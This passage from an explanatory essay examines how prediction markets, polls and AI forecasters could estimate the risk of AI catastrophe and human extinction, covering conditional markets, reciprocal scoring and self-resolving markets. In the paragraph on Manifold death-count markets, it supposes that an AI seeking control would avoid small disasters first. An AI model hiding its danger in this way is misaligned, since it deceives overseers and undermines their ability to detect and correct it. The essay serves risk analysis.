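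If the regulator responds gradually, one forecast can still be accurate after the response. Suppose the risk is 20% without repairs, and each percentage point in the forecast leads to repairs that remove half a point of risk. The forecast *f* is correct when *f* = 20% − *f*/2, which gives 13.3%. Traders who want to make money will push the price to that level. But 13.3% is lower than the risk of doing nothing, so the accurate forecast makes the repairs look less urgent than they are.

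A better question is how much the repairs would help. An operator could open one market on the chance of an attack if the regulator orders repairs and another on the chance if it doesn't, then refund every bet in the market whose condition fails. Unfortunately, these prices mix the effect of the repairs with the reasons for ordering them. Suppose everything depends on whether hackers have a new AI model that is good at finding flaws in banking software:

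| Do hackers have the model? | Chance | Attack without repairs | Attack with repairs | Regulator orders repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| No | 80% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Repairs halve the risk in either case, from 20% to 10% overall. But the regulator mostly orders them when hackers have the model, so the correct market prices are:

With repairs: (0.18 × 0.30 + 0.08 × 0.05)/0.26 = 22%

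Without repairs: (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.72 × 0.10)/0.74 = 11%

A minister comparing the two prices would think that repairs double the risk. The traders have made no mistake, but their prices reflect which situations lead to repairs, and the minister wanted to know what effect repairs have.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *Reciprocal Scoring* about mask mandates, which governments are most likely to impose when many people are dying. They would ask forecasters what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and nothing else changed. That is the right question, but no event can resolve it, so an ordinary market can't pay anyone for the answer.

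An AI doesn't need to be paid, so an operator can ask it the causal question directly. The AI could also estimate each number in the table and weight the two situations by 20% and 80% in both cases, which gives the correct 20% and 10%. Alexander suggests extending this to many factors. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but feasible for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

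AI systems did poorly on conditional questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's test about a year ago, and they seemed not to fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander interviewed expect gradual improvement, and a new benchmark should be ready within months. The institute is also using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the AI's forecast with what happens. An AI that does well in the game may still misjudge how a real regulator would act.

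### Asking about something nearer

An operator can replace a distant question with an earlier event that would make it more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths by 2030. If it does, the chance of a far larger catastrophe by 2050 is 20%, and otherwise it is 2%:

0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 2% = 3.8%

Traders can bet on the 10% and collect in 2030. If new evidence raises it to 15%, the long-range forecast rises to 4.7%. But the 2030 outcome doesn't test the 20% or the 2%, and most disagreement about AI risk is probably about numbers like those. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on extinction.

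*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* offers Manifold markets on smaller numbers of deaths from AI, to show how the probability falls as the number rises. Traders can expect to survive these events, so the prices should be less distorted than those of extinction markets. If the markets gave 10% for 100 deaths and 4% for 10,000, and the probability kept falling at that rate, the chance of AI killing everybody would be about 0.3%. But extinction might not follow the trend set by smaller accidents, because an AI that wanted to take control would have good reason to avoid causing small disasters first.

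Economic indicators are easier to measure. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Growth counts from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't qualify. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on such growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side profits on average if the chance of winning is above 20%. They should probably require a somewhat higher chance before betting, because money would be worth less to them in such a rich world. The bet doesn't measure whether the growth would be safe.

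*Save 2050* (2026) proposes scoring long-range forecasts at regular intervals against a series of indicators and the consensus of later forecasters, much as futures exchanges settle gains and losses every day. Futures prices stay close to reality partly because somebody eventually has to deliver the oil or wheat, but a forecast of human extinction has no equivalent of delivery.

### Scoring one group against another

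Karger and colleagues propose an alternative, reciprocal scoring, which doesn't require knowing the outcome. The operator divides forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate, and rewards each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If people expect the other team to try hard to forecast accurately, their best strategy is to do the same.

Forecasters paid for agreeing with each other could also all be lazy. Suppose three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their forecasts match. They could all say 500 million after careful modelling, but they would also win if they all said zero without doing any work. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one of them will do the work and expects careful people to reach the same answer.

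People may also ignore evidence that the other team might not have. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This is less reassuring when the evidence is a secret inside an AI company.

A test of the method had 1,284 people forecast things like Covid cases and oil prices a few weeks ahead. Each person was randomly offered prizes for accuracy, prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, or prizes drawn by lot. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, rewarding people for matching the panel worked slightly worse than rewarding them for accuracy. But the panel's prizes depended on what happened, so the test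 doesn't show that the method works when nobody ever learns the answer.

In August 2020, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how many American lives various Covid policies would save. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for Covid deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was almost 379,000. Of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs.

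Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for existential risks, where feedback on accuracy is slow. The answer then depends largely on which panel the operator chooses to score people against. Someone who has to match superforecasters on extinction should say about 0.4%, while someone who has to match AI experts should say 3%. If both panels share a bias, as they did about AI progress, the method rewards people for sharing it too. Two teams of similar AI systems would probably agree even more closely, but their agreement would be even weaker evidence that the forecast was accurate.

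If some questions do resolve, other people's forecasts can still make the scores less noisy. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) scores each person against the best combination of everyone else's forecasts, using outcomes to decide how much weight each person's forecasts get. Suppose an event with a 5% chance happens. On the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who said 6% gets 0.88 and someone who said 50% gets 0.25. Measured against a combined forecast of 4%, their squared errors are 0.0004 and 0.21, so the person who was closer to the true chance scores better. On real data, this method predicted people's later performance better than ordinary scoring did. It could reduce the number of rare events needed to tell forecasters apart, but it still needs enough outcomes to set the weights.

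### Markets that settle on a later forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, adapt the market scoring rule so that it doesn't need an outcome. People arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and post their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else's payment depends on whether they moved the forecast closer to the final one, *r*. Someone who moved it from *p* to *q* receives:

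*b* × [*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]

With *b* = $100, a person who raises the AI's forecast from 10% to 20% earns $8.49 if the final forecast is 25% and loses $7.72 if it is 5%. The market might close within weeks, so nobody has to tie up money for ten years. The method could even cover extinction.

People might try to mislead whoever forecasts last. The flat fee guards against this by ensuring that several people with their own evidence forecast after each paid forecaster. The number needed depends on how good their evidence is. If everyone has an independent clue that is right 80% of the time, then by the paper's formula, 21 later forecasters are enough to guarantee that one person's lie can't shift the expected final forecast by more than a percentage point. The number rises to 45 if the clues are right 70% of the time, and to 149 if they are right 60% of the time.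 These are worst-case figures, but few questions about AI risk would attract even 21 people with independent evidence.

Srinivasan and his co-authors prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium under these conditions, provided that people are also fully rational and start from the same beliefs. AI experts and superforecasters clearly don't start from the same beliefs. As under Hanson's rule, people earn nothing by repeating the AI's first forecast. But if they all get their evidence from similar chatbots, the final forecast will share the chatbots' mistakes, and the scoring rule will reward the people who made them.

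The proof has little experimental support, and Srinivasan and his co-authors call for tests. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares a market that settles on its own price to a bubble with no fundamental value. It also discusses a market on scientific replications that organisers settled at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. Its forecasts were 75% correct, but the traders had expected real outcomes to settle their bets, so their accuracy isn't evidence for the design.

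*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling a market on evidence instead of beliefs. Traders can submit evidence as well as bet, and the market closes once it has a set number of pieces. The operator then draws the winning answer at random, with better odds for answers that more of the evidence supports. This suits the paper's main example, which of two AI models is better at a task, because each piece of evidence is a test question that a model gets right or wrong. It is much less suitable for forecasting a catastrophe, because fifty arguments that AI is dangerous may all rest on the same assumption, and counting them doesn't give a probability.

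### Paying for more trading

A sponsor can also subsidise ordinary markets on AI. One proposal was to raise $55,000 and spend $30 a day on each of ten Polymarket markets for six months, paying people who posted competitive offers. The extra liquidity was meant to attract the most successful traders, who ignore markets where they can bet only small amounts.

Some evidence suggests that subsidies could help. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026), by the head of a company that sells AI forecasts, covered thousands of Kalshi and Polymarket markets. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but shorter markets showed no significant relationship between trading and accuracy. Subsidies may therefore do the most good on long questions, although the pattern could also arise if traders prefer questions that are easier to forecast.

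Better questions may matter more than extra money. The analysis found dozens of markets on AI with $25 million in trading, mostly about which company would have the top model on a certain date, and concluded that their quality was too poor to inform any decision. Important subjects don't automatically attract traders. Kalshi's weekly Covid markets averaged only $8,000 each. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a certain level, a week before the Omicron variant arrived and cases passed that level.

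For distant questions, a sponsor might do better to pay traders interest on their deposits than to pay them for posting offers. Interest at 4% on $100,000 of deposits costs $4,000 a year, while $30 a day for posting offers costs almost $11,000. Neither subsidy helps with extinction, because anyone who bet on it correctly couldn't be paid, so even a larger market would be uninformative.

### Which designs still work

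Locking up money harms exchanges most, because both sides have to leave their stakes on deposit until the question resolves. An automated market maker also ties up its sponsor's money. Prediction polls are affected least because they take no deposits, although participants may wait years for their scores.

| Design | Disaster within ten years | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker | Possible, but ties up its capital and attracts few casual bettors | Can't pay winners |
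| Exchange | Needs interest on deposits and probably subsidised offers | Price carries no information about the risk |
| Automated market maker | Works with interest and a patient sponsor | Only if it settles on a later forecast, which nobody has properly tested |
| Prediction poll | Works, with late scores | Honest opinions or reciprocal scoring |
| AI's first forecast | Needs no payment | Needs no payment, but nobody can score it directly |

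An AI can be tested on more questions than any team of superforecasters would take on. An operator can ask it for thousands of forecasts of unrelated rare events, such as dam failures, bank collapses and factory explosions, and check them within a year. If it gives each of 2,000 such events a 1% chance and is right on average, about 20 should happen, give or take nine. If the true rate is 3%, about 60 will. An AI that fails this test shouldn't be forecasting AI catastrophes, though passing it wouldn't show that the AI understands them.
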